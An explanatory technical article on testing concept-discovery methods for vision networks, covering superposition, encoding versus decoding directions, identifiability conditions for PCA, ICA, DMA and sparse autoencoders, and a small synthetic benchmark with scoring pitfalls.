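# How to test methods that discover concept directions in vision networks: synthetic ground truth and interpretability scores

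## What concept-discovery methods claim to find

Concept discovery is a family of techniques for explaining trained neural networks. Each layer of a vision network turns a photograph into a long list of numbers. The network learns how to compute these numbers during training, and they have no labels. Concept-discovery methods search the space of these numbers for directions that represent something a person could recognise, such as "striped" or "sky". Researchers define "concept" differently. The most common definition, which Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues adopt in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024), covers any notion that natural language can describe.

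Earlier methods required labeled images. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes the best-known one. An analyst collects images that show a concept and images that do not, trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups using the network's internal activations, and keeps the vector perpendicular to the boundary. Labeling costs money. A more serious problem, raised in *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2023), is that the analyst learns only about the concepts she thought to test. Methods that work without labels avoid both problems, but they return unnamed directions, and someone must then determine what, if anything, each direction represents.

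### Activations and the linear representation hypothesis

A convolutional layer outputs a grid of vectors. If the grid is 7 × 7 and the layer has 512 channels, one image yields 49 vectors of 512 numbers. Each vector, called a patch embedding, corresponds to one patch of the image. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, treat each patch embedding as a separate sample from the same 512-dimensional space. Other authors use one vector for the whole image, either the average over the grid or, in a vision transformer, a summary vector called the class token. The word "activation" covers all of these vectors.

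Looking for directions in that space makes sense only if the network stores concepts as directions, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) formulates it by giving each concept its own direction. When two concepts are present in amounts *x*₁ and *x*₂, the activation is *x*₁ times the first direction plus *x*₂ times the second. The amounts can depend on the pixels nonlinearly, but the activation must depend linearly on the amounts. The paper's main argument for expecting this is that a layer begins by taking weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can detect a linearly stored concept in one step, which it could not do if the concept were stored in a curved arrangement.

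Researchers have not settled how far the hypothesis holds. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a nonlinear feature doesn't rule out that others are linear. The survey recommends tying every such claim to a single model, layer, feature and dataset, which seems right to me as a rule for evaluators too.

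A study of vision networks gives a good reason for that rule. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) examined 46 vision encoders. Within one kind of picture, such as dots on a plain background, they paired similar images showing two and three objects, subtracted one activation from the other, and used cosine similarity to measure how closely the differences aligned. For the change from two to three, alignment was above chance in every combination of model and picture kind. When they applied a direction from one kind of picture to another, alignment was above chance in only 46.9% of cases, and for the change from dry to wet in 18.3%. In an encoder trained on class labels, the direction learned from dots had an average cosine of 0.05 with the same change in pictures of spheres, compared with 0.54 in SigLIP, which learned from images paired with text.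 A concept may therefore have several directions, one for each kind of scene, and a test that uses only one kind of scene will not reveal this.

### Superposition and polysemantic units

Concepts often don't have their own neurons, so inspecting neurons one at a time can't find them all. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more concepts than it has dimensions, along directions that are not all at right angles. Elhage and colleagues produced this effect in small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

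This arrangement makes features interfere with each other. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon lie 72° apart, and the cosine of 72° is about 0.31. If two neighbours are both fully present, projecting the activation onto the first gives 1.31 instead of 1, a case that *Math for AI safety* (2026) works through. The error is tolerable as long as few features are active together. High-dimensional layers also have far more room than a plane, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Elhage and colleagues studied toy networks trained on synthetic data, and they call it very unclear what carries over to real networks.

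A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic, and superposition makes such neurons unavoidable. Discovered directions can also be polysemantic. In the image classifier Inception V3, Graziani and colleagues found a direction for the class "police van" that responded to both vehicle parts and dog paws. They grouped the images that activated it most strongly and got two cleaner directions, one for the police logo and one for dog fur.

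### How the methods propose directions

Most discovery methods solve one problem under different restrictions. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, stack the activations as the rows of a matrix **A** and look for two smaller matrices with **A** ≈ **UV**ᵀ. The columns of **V** are the proposed directions, and each row of **U** lists how much of each direction goes into one activation. All the methods minimise the squared error of this approximation. They differ in what they allow **U** and **V** to be. Fel and colleagues also compared three of them on the last layer of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, over ten ImageNet classes:

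| Method | Restriction | Reconstruction error | Instability across data subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | directions orthogonal | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| k-means | one direction per activation | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | no negative entries in **U** or **V** | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | few non-zero amounts, computed by a network | not compared | not compared |

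Lower is better in both numeric columns. PCA returns the directions along which the activations vary most. It reconstructs the activations best, but its directions change most from one subset of the data to another. It can also miss a concept entirely. If every dog photograph shows a dog's head, the head adds no variation within the class, so PCA doesn't find it. PCA also requires its directions to be at right angles to each other, which fits badly with superposition.

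K-means assigns each activation to its nearest cluster centre and uses the centres as concept directions. This implicitly assumes one concept per activation, so a patch that is both striped and furry has to count as one or the other. NMF allows mixtures, but it builds each activation only by adding parts, never by subtracting them. That suits layers whose outputs cannot be negative, and it tends to give directions that people find easy to interpret. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a handful of them. The directions don't have to be positive or at right angles to each other, and there can be more of them than the layer has dimensions. The SAE does assume sparsity, meaning that few concepts are present at once.

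Directional clustering builds on an observation by Doumanoglou and colleagues (2023) that, in a good set of concept detectors for car, plane and sky, only one should fire on a given patch. Their method therefore learns a set of directions, each with a threshold, so that every patch falls on the positive side of only a few. It is not trained to reconstruct the activation. The 2023 version forced the directions to be orthogonal. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) dropped that condition and gave each concept two directions instead of one.

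### Writing and reading: the data model

The reason for two directions lies in a simple model of where activations come from, which the 2025 paper states as

**x** = **Sα** + **Dβ** + **c**.

Each column of **S** is the direction of one concept, scaled to length 1, and **α** lists how much of each concept the patch contains. The columns of **D** are distractors, directions along which the activation varies for reasons unrelated to any concept of interest, and **β** lists the amount of each distractor. The vector **c** is an offset that all activations share.

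The encoding direction of a concept is its column in **S**. If the amount of sky in a patch increases and nothing else changes, the activation moves in the direction of the sky column. The decoding direction is the vector **w** onto which we project the activation to measure the amount of sky. To isolate that amount, **w** must have a dot product of 1 with the sky column and 0 with the direction of every other concept and every distractor. The projection then equals the amount of sky plus a fixed offset from **c**.

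*Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the direction for reading a concept differs from the direction for writing it. The concept's direction is (1, 0) and the distractor's is (1, 1), so 0.5 of the concept and 2 of the distractor produce the activation (2.5, 2). The dot product with (1, 0) is 2.5 instead of the correct 0.5. The dot product with (1, −1) is 0.5, because the distractor cancels. The correct reading direction is therefore 45° from the writing direction. If the distractor's direction changes, the reading direction must change too, even though the concept is still written in the same direction. The two directions agree only when the distractor is perpendicular to the concept.

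Superposition can rule out a perfect decoding direction. In the pentagon, no nonzero vector is perpendicular to all four of the other features, so every linear reading of a feature contains some interference.

Comparing methods requires knowing which kind of direction each one returns. Factorisation methods return candidate encoding directions, since their dictionary entries add up to the activation. Directional clustering yields decoding directions first. The terminology is confusing for SAEs, because the vectors in the "decoder" add up to the activation and are therefore encoding directions in the sense used here. Linear classifiers trained on labels give decoding directions, but analysts have long treated these as encoding directions. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared classifier weights with the difference between the average activations of images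 with and without a concept, using three datasets in which they could add or remove the concept. The classifier weights separated the two groups of images better. However, the difference of averages was closer to the true change in activation in every convolutional layer of VGG16 that they tested.

### Four claims about a direction

A paper that announces a "snow" direction may be asserting any of four things.

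- **Recovery:** the direction is one the network really has, a column of **S** or the matching decoding direction.
- **Interpretability:** people can understand it, and would agree on a name.
- **Validity:** it tracks the attribute in the name and not something that usually accompanies it.
- **Influence:** the network's output depends on it.

A classifier might be trained on photographs in which most wolves stand in snow and most dogs on grass. Suppose a method finds a direction whose highest-scoring images all show snowy ground. People readily call it "snow", so it is interpretable. But if white sand scores just as high, the direction responds to pale ground and the name is not valid. If sand scores low and the direction does respond to snow, the wolf score may still depend entirely on ears and muzzle, in which case the direction has no influence on that score. A more troubling error occurs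 when reviewers label a direction "wolf" because every top image contains one, but the direction responds to snow. Adding it to an activation raises the wolf score, so it does have influence, but an explanation based on its label is false.

Recovery can fail even when the other three hold. The network might store snow and fir trees along two directions, and a method might return their sum. People would name the sum "winter forest", it would track winter forests, and the output could well depend on it. Elhage and colleagues make the same distinction when they say that "cat" and "car" are features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of features. They also concede that they have no satisfactory definition of a feature, which makes it hard even to say what recovery would mean on a real network.

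Real datasets contain such misleading cues, and researchers also add them on purpose. Band-aids and rulers appear in some images of one skin-cancer dataset, and Pahde and colleagues stamped the time onto 1% of its melanoma images to encourage the network to use the stamp as a shortcut. Yeh and colleagues recount an experiment with photographs of cabs that carried the caption "cab". Some of the networks learned to rely on the caption and others on the vehicle, and a reviewer who looks only at captioned cabs cannot tell which networks rely on the caption.

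Testing a concept's influence with the direction that reads it, instead of its encoding direction, can also give the wrong answer. In the two-dimensional example, snow is the concept and overall brightness is the distractor. Suppose the wolf score equals the second coordinate of the activation. Moving along the encoding direction (1, 0) leaves the score unchanged, so snow has no effect on it. Moving along (1, −1), which reads snow perfectly, lowers the score by 1, and a tester would wrongly conclude that snow lowers the wolf score.

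Papers often treat different claims about concept directions as the same. In their survey of the linear representation hypothesis, Lee and colleagues find that authors conflate whether a feature is linearly readable in a layer with whether later layers use it. A classifier trained on activations can support only the first claim. Doumanoglou and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in their argument, writing that a decoding direction locates a concept in an image but gives no information on whether the prediction depends on it. Yet their abstract moves from recovering known directions in synthetic data to revealing the "mechanism" of real networks. They evaluate real networks with interpretability scores and tests of influence, which are good evidence of interpretability and influence but only indirect evidence that the method has recovered the network's concept directions.

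### Why there are two routes

Recovery is hard to test because a trained network comes with no record of **S**. Researchers can inspect the weights and compute the activations, but they have to infer the learned concept directions and their amounts from **x** alone. Many pairs of **U** and **V** reproduce the same activations equally well, and only further assumptions, such as sparsity, can single one out (the problem of identifiability). Human labels can't replace the missing record, because they list the concepts people thought worth annotating, and the network may have learned different ones. Sonthalia and colleagues note that it remains unclear whether SAEs recover the "true" directions in vision models.

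One way around this is to use synthetic data. The evaluator chooses **S**, **D** and **c**, drawing the amounts at random, and computes the activations. The method receives only the activations, and the evaluator compares its results with the true values. This tests recovery directly, but only for activations that follow the evaluator's equation. The other way is to use the real network and test whether a direction matches annotated regions, whether it is coherent according to people or automated scores, whether it responds when one attribute changes, and whether changing the direction changes the output. A "winter forest" direction that combines snow and firs could do well on all of these tests, and annotated images would reveal the combination only if some of them showed snow without firs.

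## When the true directions can be recovered at all

A concept-discovery method can return wrong directions because it searched badly or because the activations don't contain enough information to single out the true ones. Better searching won't help in the second case. An evaluator should check whether the information is there before running anything, since a low recovery score means little if several sets of directions explain the data equally well.

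### Why perfect reconstruction does not settle it

Write the factorisation of the activations as **X** = **ZD**, with the amounts in **Z** and the concept directions as the rows of **D** (here the dictionary, not the distractors of the data model). For any invertible matrix **R**,

**X** = (**ZR**⁻¹)(**RD**),

because **R**⁻¹ and **R** cancel. The rows of **RD** are a different set of directions, and they reproduce every activation exactly.

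Suppose a network represents snow along the direction (1, 0) and fir trees along (0, 1). A patch with 2 units of snow and 1 of fir has the activation (2, 1). A second dictionary could keep the fir direction but replace the snow direction with a "winter forest" direction, (1, 1). The same patch is then 2 units of winter forest minus 1 of fir, and every other patch can be rewritten in the same way. NMF forbids negative amounts, which rules out the second dictionary for this patch because the patch has more snow than fir. If every patch in the dataset had at least as much fir as snow, both dictionaries would satisfy this constraint. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, treat this ambiguity as the basic limitation of unsupervised concept discovery, since both dictionaries have the same reconstruction loss.

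The further assumption usually concerns the statistics of the amounts, but these don't always help. For example, if two concepts are at right angles and their amounts, *z*₁ and *z*₂, are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, the joint density is proportional to exp(−(*z*₁² + *z*₂²)/2). This depends only on the distance from the origin, so the activations form a round cloud. Rotating the directions by 45° gives new amounts, (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and (*z*₂ − *z*₁)/√2, which are also independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The two dictionaries therefore give the same distribution of activations, and no method can tell them apart, even with unlimited data.

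The ambiguity disappears when the amounts are uniform. If each amount is equally likely to fall anywhere between −√3 and √3, the variance is still 1, but the cloud is a square, so rotating it makes a visible difference. The histogram is flat along a true axis and triangular along the diagonal, where it looks more like a Gaussian. Excess kurtosis, a measure of shape that equals 0 for a Gaussian, is −1.2 along a true axis, −0.9 halfway to the diagonal and −0.6 on the diagonal. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this difference by searching for the directions along which the data are least Gaussian. PCA can't, because it uses only correlations, and the rotated amounts are uncorrelated in both examples. In the square they are still dependent. After a 45° rotation, for example, when one amount takes its largest possible value, the other must be 0.

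### A definition, and what PCA and ICA need

Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, made recoverability a formal requirement for concept discovery. In their set-up, *K* true components with amounts **z** generate an image, and a trained encoder turns the image into an embedding **e** of *K* numbers. A discovery method returns a *K* × *K* matrix **M** with one direction per row, and **Me** is its reading of the image. The method identifies the components if it is guaranteed to find an **M** such that

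**Me** = **PΛz** for every **z**,

where **P** only changes the order and the diagonal matrix **Λ** only rescales. Each reading must therefore follow one true component and ignore the rest. The rows of **M** are decoding directions, and the columns of its inverse are the matching encoding directions.

This set-up already assumes that the embedding is an invertible linear function of the amounts, with exactly as many components as dimensions. This rules out superposition and means that any distractor must count as a component.

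Within these limits, Leemann and colleagues carried over two classical results. One is that PCA identifies the components if they are uncorrelated, have unequal variances and lie at right angles to each other. Without the right angles, PCA can fail. Two independent Gaussian amounts with standard deviations 2 and 1, written along the coordinate axes, give an elliptical cloud, and PCA correctly returns the axes of the ellipse. But two independent unit-variance Gaussian amounts written along the non-perpendicular directions (√2, 1/√2) and (−√2, 1/√2) give the same ellipse, so PCA returns the same perpendicular axes and misses the true directions. Leemann and colleagues think networks are rather unlikely to store concepts at right angles.

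ICA does not require the directions to be orthogonal. It identifies components written in any linearly independent directions, provided that their amounts are statistically independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, since the rotation ambiguity arises only with two or more. Independence is a strong assumption for photographs. The study opens with an ImageNet classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, apparently because most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds. To explain that mistake, a method has to separate darkness from the things that usually accompany it.

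### Two methods for concepts that occur together

The study's two methods rely on assumptions about how images are made instead of assumptions about how often concepts co-occur. Both start from the image generator's Jacobian, a table of how strongly each pixel changes when each component changes slightly.

Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) assumes that no two components affect the same pixel in any given image. The colour of a bird's wings and the colour of its head satisfy this, and the regions may move from one image to the next. DMA also needs a faithful encoder, meaning one that keeps the components linearly readable and ignores any change in the image that no component could have caused. The gradient of a correct reading then covers only the pixels of its own component, while the gradient of a reading that mixes wings and head covers both regions. At least one other reading must also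 involve the wings or the head, because otherwise the full set of readings couldn't separate the two, so at least two gradients overlap. The algorithm adjusts **M** until the overlaps vanish. The theorem holds whether or not white wings usually come with white heads, because the overlap is a property of single images.

Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) allows two components to change the same pixels, as long as the two patterns of change are perpendicular. This covers more kinds of image, but the rotation problem returns. If two perpendicular patterns are always equally strong, rotating them gives another perpendicular pair. For example, a sky split into "left sky" and "right sky" could equally be split into "upper sky" and "lower sky". IMA therefore also requires the relative strength of the components' effects to differ between at least two images.

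### What the experiments found

Leemann and colleagues first checked the theory on two sets of drawn images with exactly known derivatives. In FourBars, three bars change shade and a fourth moves up and down. These effects occupy disjoint regions but are equally strong. In ColorBar, a single bar changes colour, width and height, so the effects overlap but differ in strength. As predicted, only DMA recovered the components of FourBars, and only IMA recovered those of ColorBar.

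They then tested discovery methods on more than 300 embedding spaces from trained encoders. Their main measure was DCI, a score from 0 to 1 that comes from research on disentanglement (learning embeddings in which each axis carries one factor). To compute it, they trained predictors of the true components from the discovered readings. A reading gets 1 if it helps to predict only one component and 0 if it helps equally with all of them. They computed the score on uncorrelated images so that correlations in the data used for the encoders and discovery methods couldn't distort it.

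The central test used Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes with six known factors, among them the floor colour, the background and the object's size. The authors trained four kinds of variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and rebuilds them, and made one pair of factors correlated at a time. These were the average scores when floor and background were correlated:

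| Autoencoder | Its own axes | PCA | ICA | IMA | DMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetaVAE | 0.497 | 0.263 | 0.574 | 0.617 | 0.641 |
| FactorVAE | 0.507 | 0.358 | 0.294 | 0.551 | 0.584 |
| BetaTCVAE | 0.619 | 0.400 | 0.540 | 0.623 | 0.666 |
| DipVAE | 0.631 | 0.158 | 0.630 | 0.644 | 0.684 |

The abstract's "up to 29%" is the relative gain over the autoencoder's own axes in the first row, where DMA raised the score from 0.497 to 0.641. The gain over ICA, the best of the older methods in that row, is about 12%. DMA had the best score in 11 of the 12 combinations of autoencoder and correlated pair, but its median gain over the autoencoder's own axes was only 8%. In the remaining combination (FactorVAE, with orientation and size correlated), it scored 0.556, against 0.712 for the autoencoder's own axes. The scores are averages over all six factors, several of which the autoencoders already separated,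 so they understate the effect on the correlated pair.

ICA did best when its own conditions held. Training a small classifier on Shapes3D pushed the embeddings into clusters, which made their distribution far from Gaussian. When the factors were uncorrelated, ICA scored 0.652 and DMA 0.369. With a fairly strong correlation between two factors, ICA dropped to 0.311 and DMA scored 0.392, which was the highest of any method but still not a good recovery.

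Another experiment used factors drawn from a Gaussian distribution. DMA and IMA scored about 0.145 higher than the BetaVAE's own axes until the correlation between floor and background reached 0.85. Beyond that the advantage disappeared, possibly because the encoder had merged the two factors, in which case no later step could separate them.

Recovery was harder on photographs of a moving robot arm, where the autoencoder's own axes scored best in 5 of 12 combinations. The authors attribute this to the encoders, which rebuilt the background well but blurred the arm. An encoder that has lost a component is not faithful. They also applied the methods to a ResNet50 classifier of bird species, with 512 dimensions. Its true components are unknown, so they could only match 30 directions to annotated attributes such as "primary color: white". The average rank correlation with the best-matching attribute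 was 0.56 for DMA, 0.44 for PCA and 0.39 for ICA, and they report that PCA and ICA did little better than random directions. This experiment can't show recovery, and the authors call it an initial attempt.

### What sparsity adds

Leemann and colleagues' definition no longer applies under superposition, where the amounts of *K* concepts must be recovered from fewer than *K* numbers. Even someone who knew every direction couldn't solve for the amounts by linear algebra alone. Sparsity can provide the missing constraints if most of the amounts are zero for any given input.

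If the concept directions in a plane are (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, the activation (1, 1) could be 1 of the first direction plus 1 of the second, or √2 of the diagonal alone. Only the diagonal fits if at most one concept can be present, but both answers fit if two can be.

The general rule uses the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. Amounts with at most *k* non-zero entries are unique if the spark exceeds 2*k*. If two different sets of such amounts gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2*k* directions that adds up to zero, which is impossible when the spark exceeds 2*k*. The three directions in the plane have spark 3, which is enough to guarantee uniqueness for *k* = 1 but not for *k* = 2.

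Zhou and Klindt (2026) apply this rule to trained classifiers in *Complete or Sparse*. They assume that the label probabilities depend on the concept amounts through a linear map followed by a softmax, and they count the independent combinations of concepts that affect the labels. If the layer has at least that many dimensions, the part of the activation that an optimal classifier uses is linear in the amounts. If the concepts are also sparse and the original map satisfies the spark condition, the classifier satisfies it too, and the amounts are recoverable even when concepts outnumber dimensions. If the layer has too few dimensions, the best encoder is generally nonlinear, so there may be no set of concept directions for a method to find. In simulations with eight relevant combinations, a nonlinear encoder fitted the labels better than a linear one at 2, 4 and 6 dimensions, while both fitted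 almost perfectly at 8 and 10.

Their simulations also show why linear readability is a weaker result than recovery. With as many neurons as concepts, every network they trained preserved the amounts almost perfectly up to some linear transformation, which does not reduce the ambiguity of **R**. Single neurons matched single concepts only when the amounts were sparse and non-negative and neuron activations were constrained to be non-negative.

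The spark condition guarantees that a unique sparse answer exists, but not that an SAE will find it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how a standard SAE can miss it. The paper's example puts three concepts in two dimensions, along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Amounts of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 give the activation (0.5, 0.2), because the second and third concepts mostly cancel. An SAE with exactly the right directions reconstructs this activation perfectly but reports amounts of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so it misses the third concept and makes the second, which is actually the strongest, look weaker than the first.

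Cui and colleagues prove that the best SAE is unique and recovers the true directions if no two directions have a positive dot product and the SAE has one latent per concept. The proof holds in the limit where each concept's chance of being present approaches zero, so that hardly any activation contains two concepts at once. Real activations are unlikely to be so sparse. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that an SAE training algorithm with adaptive biases recovers all the true features under the paper's own statistical model of the data. This guarantee is specific to that algorithm and data model, so it doesn't cover SAEs in general.

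The directions themselves are also unknown, which adds requirements. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask for something weaker than recovery. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if two independent trainings on unlimited data would give almost the same directions and amounts, apart from order and sign. Both trainings could still agree on a wrong dictionary, but if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The proof needs four things:

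- The reconstruction error must be low.
- The directions active in any two inputs must, taken together, be close to perpendicular.
- Concepts must occur in varied company, so that no two always appear together.
- The amounts must vary enough within each combination of concepts.

The requirement about angles is a relaxed form of the restricted isometry property:

(1 − δ)‖**z**‖² ≤ ‖**zD**‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖**z**‖².

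The property requires a sparse combination of directions to be about as long as its list of amounts, within a tolerance δ. Two directions 45° apart meet this requirement poorly. Adding one unit of the first and subtracting one unit of the second gives a squared length of 0.59, compared with 2 for perpendicular directions. Exchanging one concept for the other therefore changes the activation much less, and a small reconstruction error can hide the exchange. The original property covers every possible combination of *k* directions, which is too many to check. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations that occur in the data, and they can estimate this weaker version from a trained SAE.

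One set of tests on synthetic data separates what the data determine from what the algorithm finds. The tests mixed 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, using both positive and negative amounts. A standard SAE, which allows only positive amounts, returned dictionaries that differed widely between training runs. Allowing negative amounts removed most of the disagreement, and an encoder that refined its answer over five steps removed nearly all the rest, so the information needed for consistent dictionaries was already in the data. On activations from DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, the five-step encoder reconstructed better than the standard SAE but gave less consistent dictionaries.

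### When real concepts break the conditions

Real concepts often violate these conditions. Snow and fir trees often occur together. Every dalmatian is a dog, so the two concepts can't be independent. An object's shape and colour affect the same pixels. Leemann and colleagues accept that most practical cases don't strictly meet their conditions, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that an SAE can return a reconstruction even when the features violate its assumptions. The output may therefore give no sign of the problem.

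When a condition for recovery fails, recovery tends to fail in a particular way, so an evaluator who knows the conditions knows what to look for. Nested concepts are an example. Suppose a network writes "dog" and "spotted" along separate directions, and a dalmatian activates both. An SAE that must use few latents can represent dalmatians with one latent instead of two by learning the sum of the two directions. The dog latent then fails to activate on dalmatians, although it still activates on other dogs and its top images all look right. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAE features, describes this failure, known as absorption, as a consequence of the sparsity objective whenever features form a hierarchy. Changing the SAE's size or sparsity doesn't fix it.

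The other conditions lead to similar predictions:

| What is true of the concepts | Method at risk | Failure to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Two have equal variance | PCA | an arbitrary rotation of the pair |
| Their directions are oblique | PCA | directions forced to right angles |
| Two are Gaussian | ICA | an arbitrary mixture of the pair |
| They are correlated | ICA | mixtures of the correlated concepts |
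| They change the same pixels | DMA | mixtures of the overlapping concepts |
| Many are present at once | SAE | amounts too small or missing |
| One is a special case of another | SAE | the general latent silent on the special case |
| Two always occur together | SAE | one merged direction |

This reply is limited because the theorems describe what happens when a condition holds, and most do not establish how fast recovery declines when it holds only approximately. Shapes3D only roughly meets DMA's assumptions, yet DMA usually helped there, by 2% to 29%. On a real network, an evaluator can measure an SAE's reconstruction error and the angles between directions that are active together, but cannot check whether the true concepts are independent.

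With synthetic data the evaluator controls every condition, so a result that contradicts the theory is informative. If a method fails when all its conditions hold, the likely cause is the optimiser or the code. If it succeeds when success should be impossible, as with two Gaussian concepts of equal variance, the answer has leaked in from somewhere other than the data. The algorithm's starting point is a common source of leaks and easy to overlook. One version of DMA initialises **M** to the identity matrix, so it would start at the right answer if the true directions lay along the coordinate axes. Leemann and colleagues avoided this in FourBars and ColorBar by scrambling the embeddings with a random matrix.

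## Running a small synthetic test and scoring it

In their 2025 paper, Doumanoglou and colleagues tested their method for finding pairs of encoding and decoding directions on a synthetic dataset with only three concepts. The dataset is a good first example because an evaluator can work out by hand what a correct method should return.

### Building the data

Each artificial image consists of two patches, and each patch contains one of three concepts, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Images of class *a* contain concepts 0 and 1, class *b* contains 0 and 2, and class *c* contains 1 and 2. There are no pixels. The authors computed the patch embeddings directly from the data model **x** = **Sα** + **Dβ** + **c**, in eight dimensions, with these ingredients:

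- Three concept directions and two distractor directions, all random vectors of length 1.
- A concept amount drawn uniformly between 2.75 and 5 if the patch contains the concept, and between 0 and 2.25 if it doesn't.
- A distractor amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 5, whatever the patch contains.
- An offset of 10 in every coordinate, which keeps the embeddings positive, as they would be after a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero (a ReLU).

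With 1,000 images per class, this gives 6,000 patches, 2,000 for each concept. The random directions are well short of perpendicular, with cosines from 0.21 to 0.42 between two concepts and from 0.22 to 0.45 between a concept and a distractor.

The method also needs a classifier, because one of its loss terms depends on a network's predictions. That term moves every patch to a point on the decision boundary of every concept detector, and adds a penalty if the classifier's predictions are still confident there. The classifier trained for this test averages the two patches and applies one linear layer. It labelled 96.33% of test images correctly.

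An evaluator should check whether a figure like that reflects poor training. Here it doesn't, because averaging over two patches makes some images ambiguous. The amounts of an absent concept can add up to as much as 4.5, while those of a concept present in one of the patches can add up to as little as 2.75. The best possible accuracy is therefore about 97.1%.

### Why encoding and decoding directions need separate scores

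Cosine similarity to the concept's column in **S** is a natural score for a discovered encoding direction, because the two should point the same way, but it can be badly misleading for a decoding direction.

Suppose the concept's direction is **s** = (1, 0) and the distractor's is **d** = (0.8, 0.6). The vector **w** = (1, −4/3) has a dot product of 1 with **s** and of 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 with **d**, so it reads the concept perfectly. Its length is 5/3, which makes its cosine with **s** only 0.6. Projecting onto **s** itself would score a perfect cosine but add 0.8 of the distractor to every reading. If the two amounts are independent and equally variable, the two scores rank the vectors in opposite orders:

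| Vector used to read the concept | Cosine with **s** | Correlation of reading with true amount |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −4/3) | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The effect is milder in the toy experiment. The published cosines imply that the shortest perfect decoding directions have cosines of 0.82, 0.88 and 0.87 with their encoding directions.

Comparing a discovered decoding direction with these ideal ones can also mislead. The embeddings vary along only five directions in an eight-dimensional space, so some vectors are perpendicular to all five. Adding such a vector to **w** shifts every reading by the same constant and changes nothing else. Infinitely many decoding directions are therefore equally correct, and the cosine between two of them can be low. It is better to compare the discovered direction's readings with the true amounts.

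### Estimating an encoding direction from readings

To get an encoding direction from each decoding direction, Doumanoglou and colleagues adapted an estimator from Kindermans and colleagues. If *z* is the reading of a concept in each patch, the estimate is

**ŝ** = cov[**x**, *z*] / var[*z*].

The numerator is a vector of the covariances between each activation coordinate and *z*. Dividing it by the variance of *z* gives each coordinate's regression slope, which is the average change in that coordinate when *z* rises by 1.

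To see when this returns the true direction, take *z* to be the true amount and write the activation as **x** = *z***s** + **r**, where **r** is everything else. Then cov[**x**, *z*] = var[*z*]**s** + cov[**r**, *z*], and so

**ŝ** = **s** + cov[**r**, *z*] / var[*z*].

The estimate is correct if the rest of the activation is uncorrelated with the concept's amount, even if the distractor isn't perpendicular to the concept. With **s** = (1, 0) and **d** = (0.8, 0.6), an independent distractor leaves the estimate at (1, 0). But if the distractor rises by 0.5 on average whenever the concept rises by 1, the estimate becomes (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.4, 0.3), and collecting more data won't correct it.

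Kindermans and colleagues derived the formula by requiring that whatever remains of the input after subtracting the estimated signal should not predict the neuron's output. This requirement can be checked on a real network, where **s** is unknown. For each neuron in VGG16, they subtracted the estimated signal from the input and measured how well the best linear combination of the remainder predicted the output. The better the estimate, the worse this prediction should be. In the higher layers, using the neuron's own weight vector as the direction removed hardly more information about the output than using a random one. The estimator removed much more, partly because the formula sets the correlation between the remainder and the output to zero on the data used to fit it. The near-random result for the weights is more informative, because it suggests that distractors largely determine where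 the weights point.

The linear formula worked less well in VGG16's fully connected layers, where a considerable correlation remained. A ReLU discards a neuron's negative outputs, so the weights need to cancel distractors only when the output is positive. Estimating separate directions for positive and negative outputs gave better results in those layers.

The toy data break the formula's condition in another way. Each patch contains only one concept, so a patch with a lot of concept 0 has little of concepts 1 and 2. Given the ranges above, the estimator applied to all patches should return **s**₀ − 0.40**s**₁ − 0.40**s**₂ for concept 0, and the corresponding combinations for concepts 1 and 2. The cosines with the true directions are then between 0.77 and 0.79.

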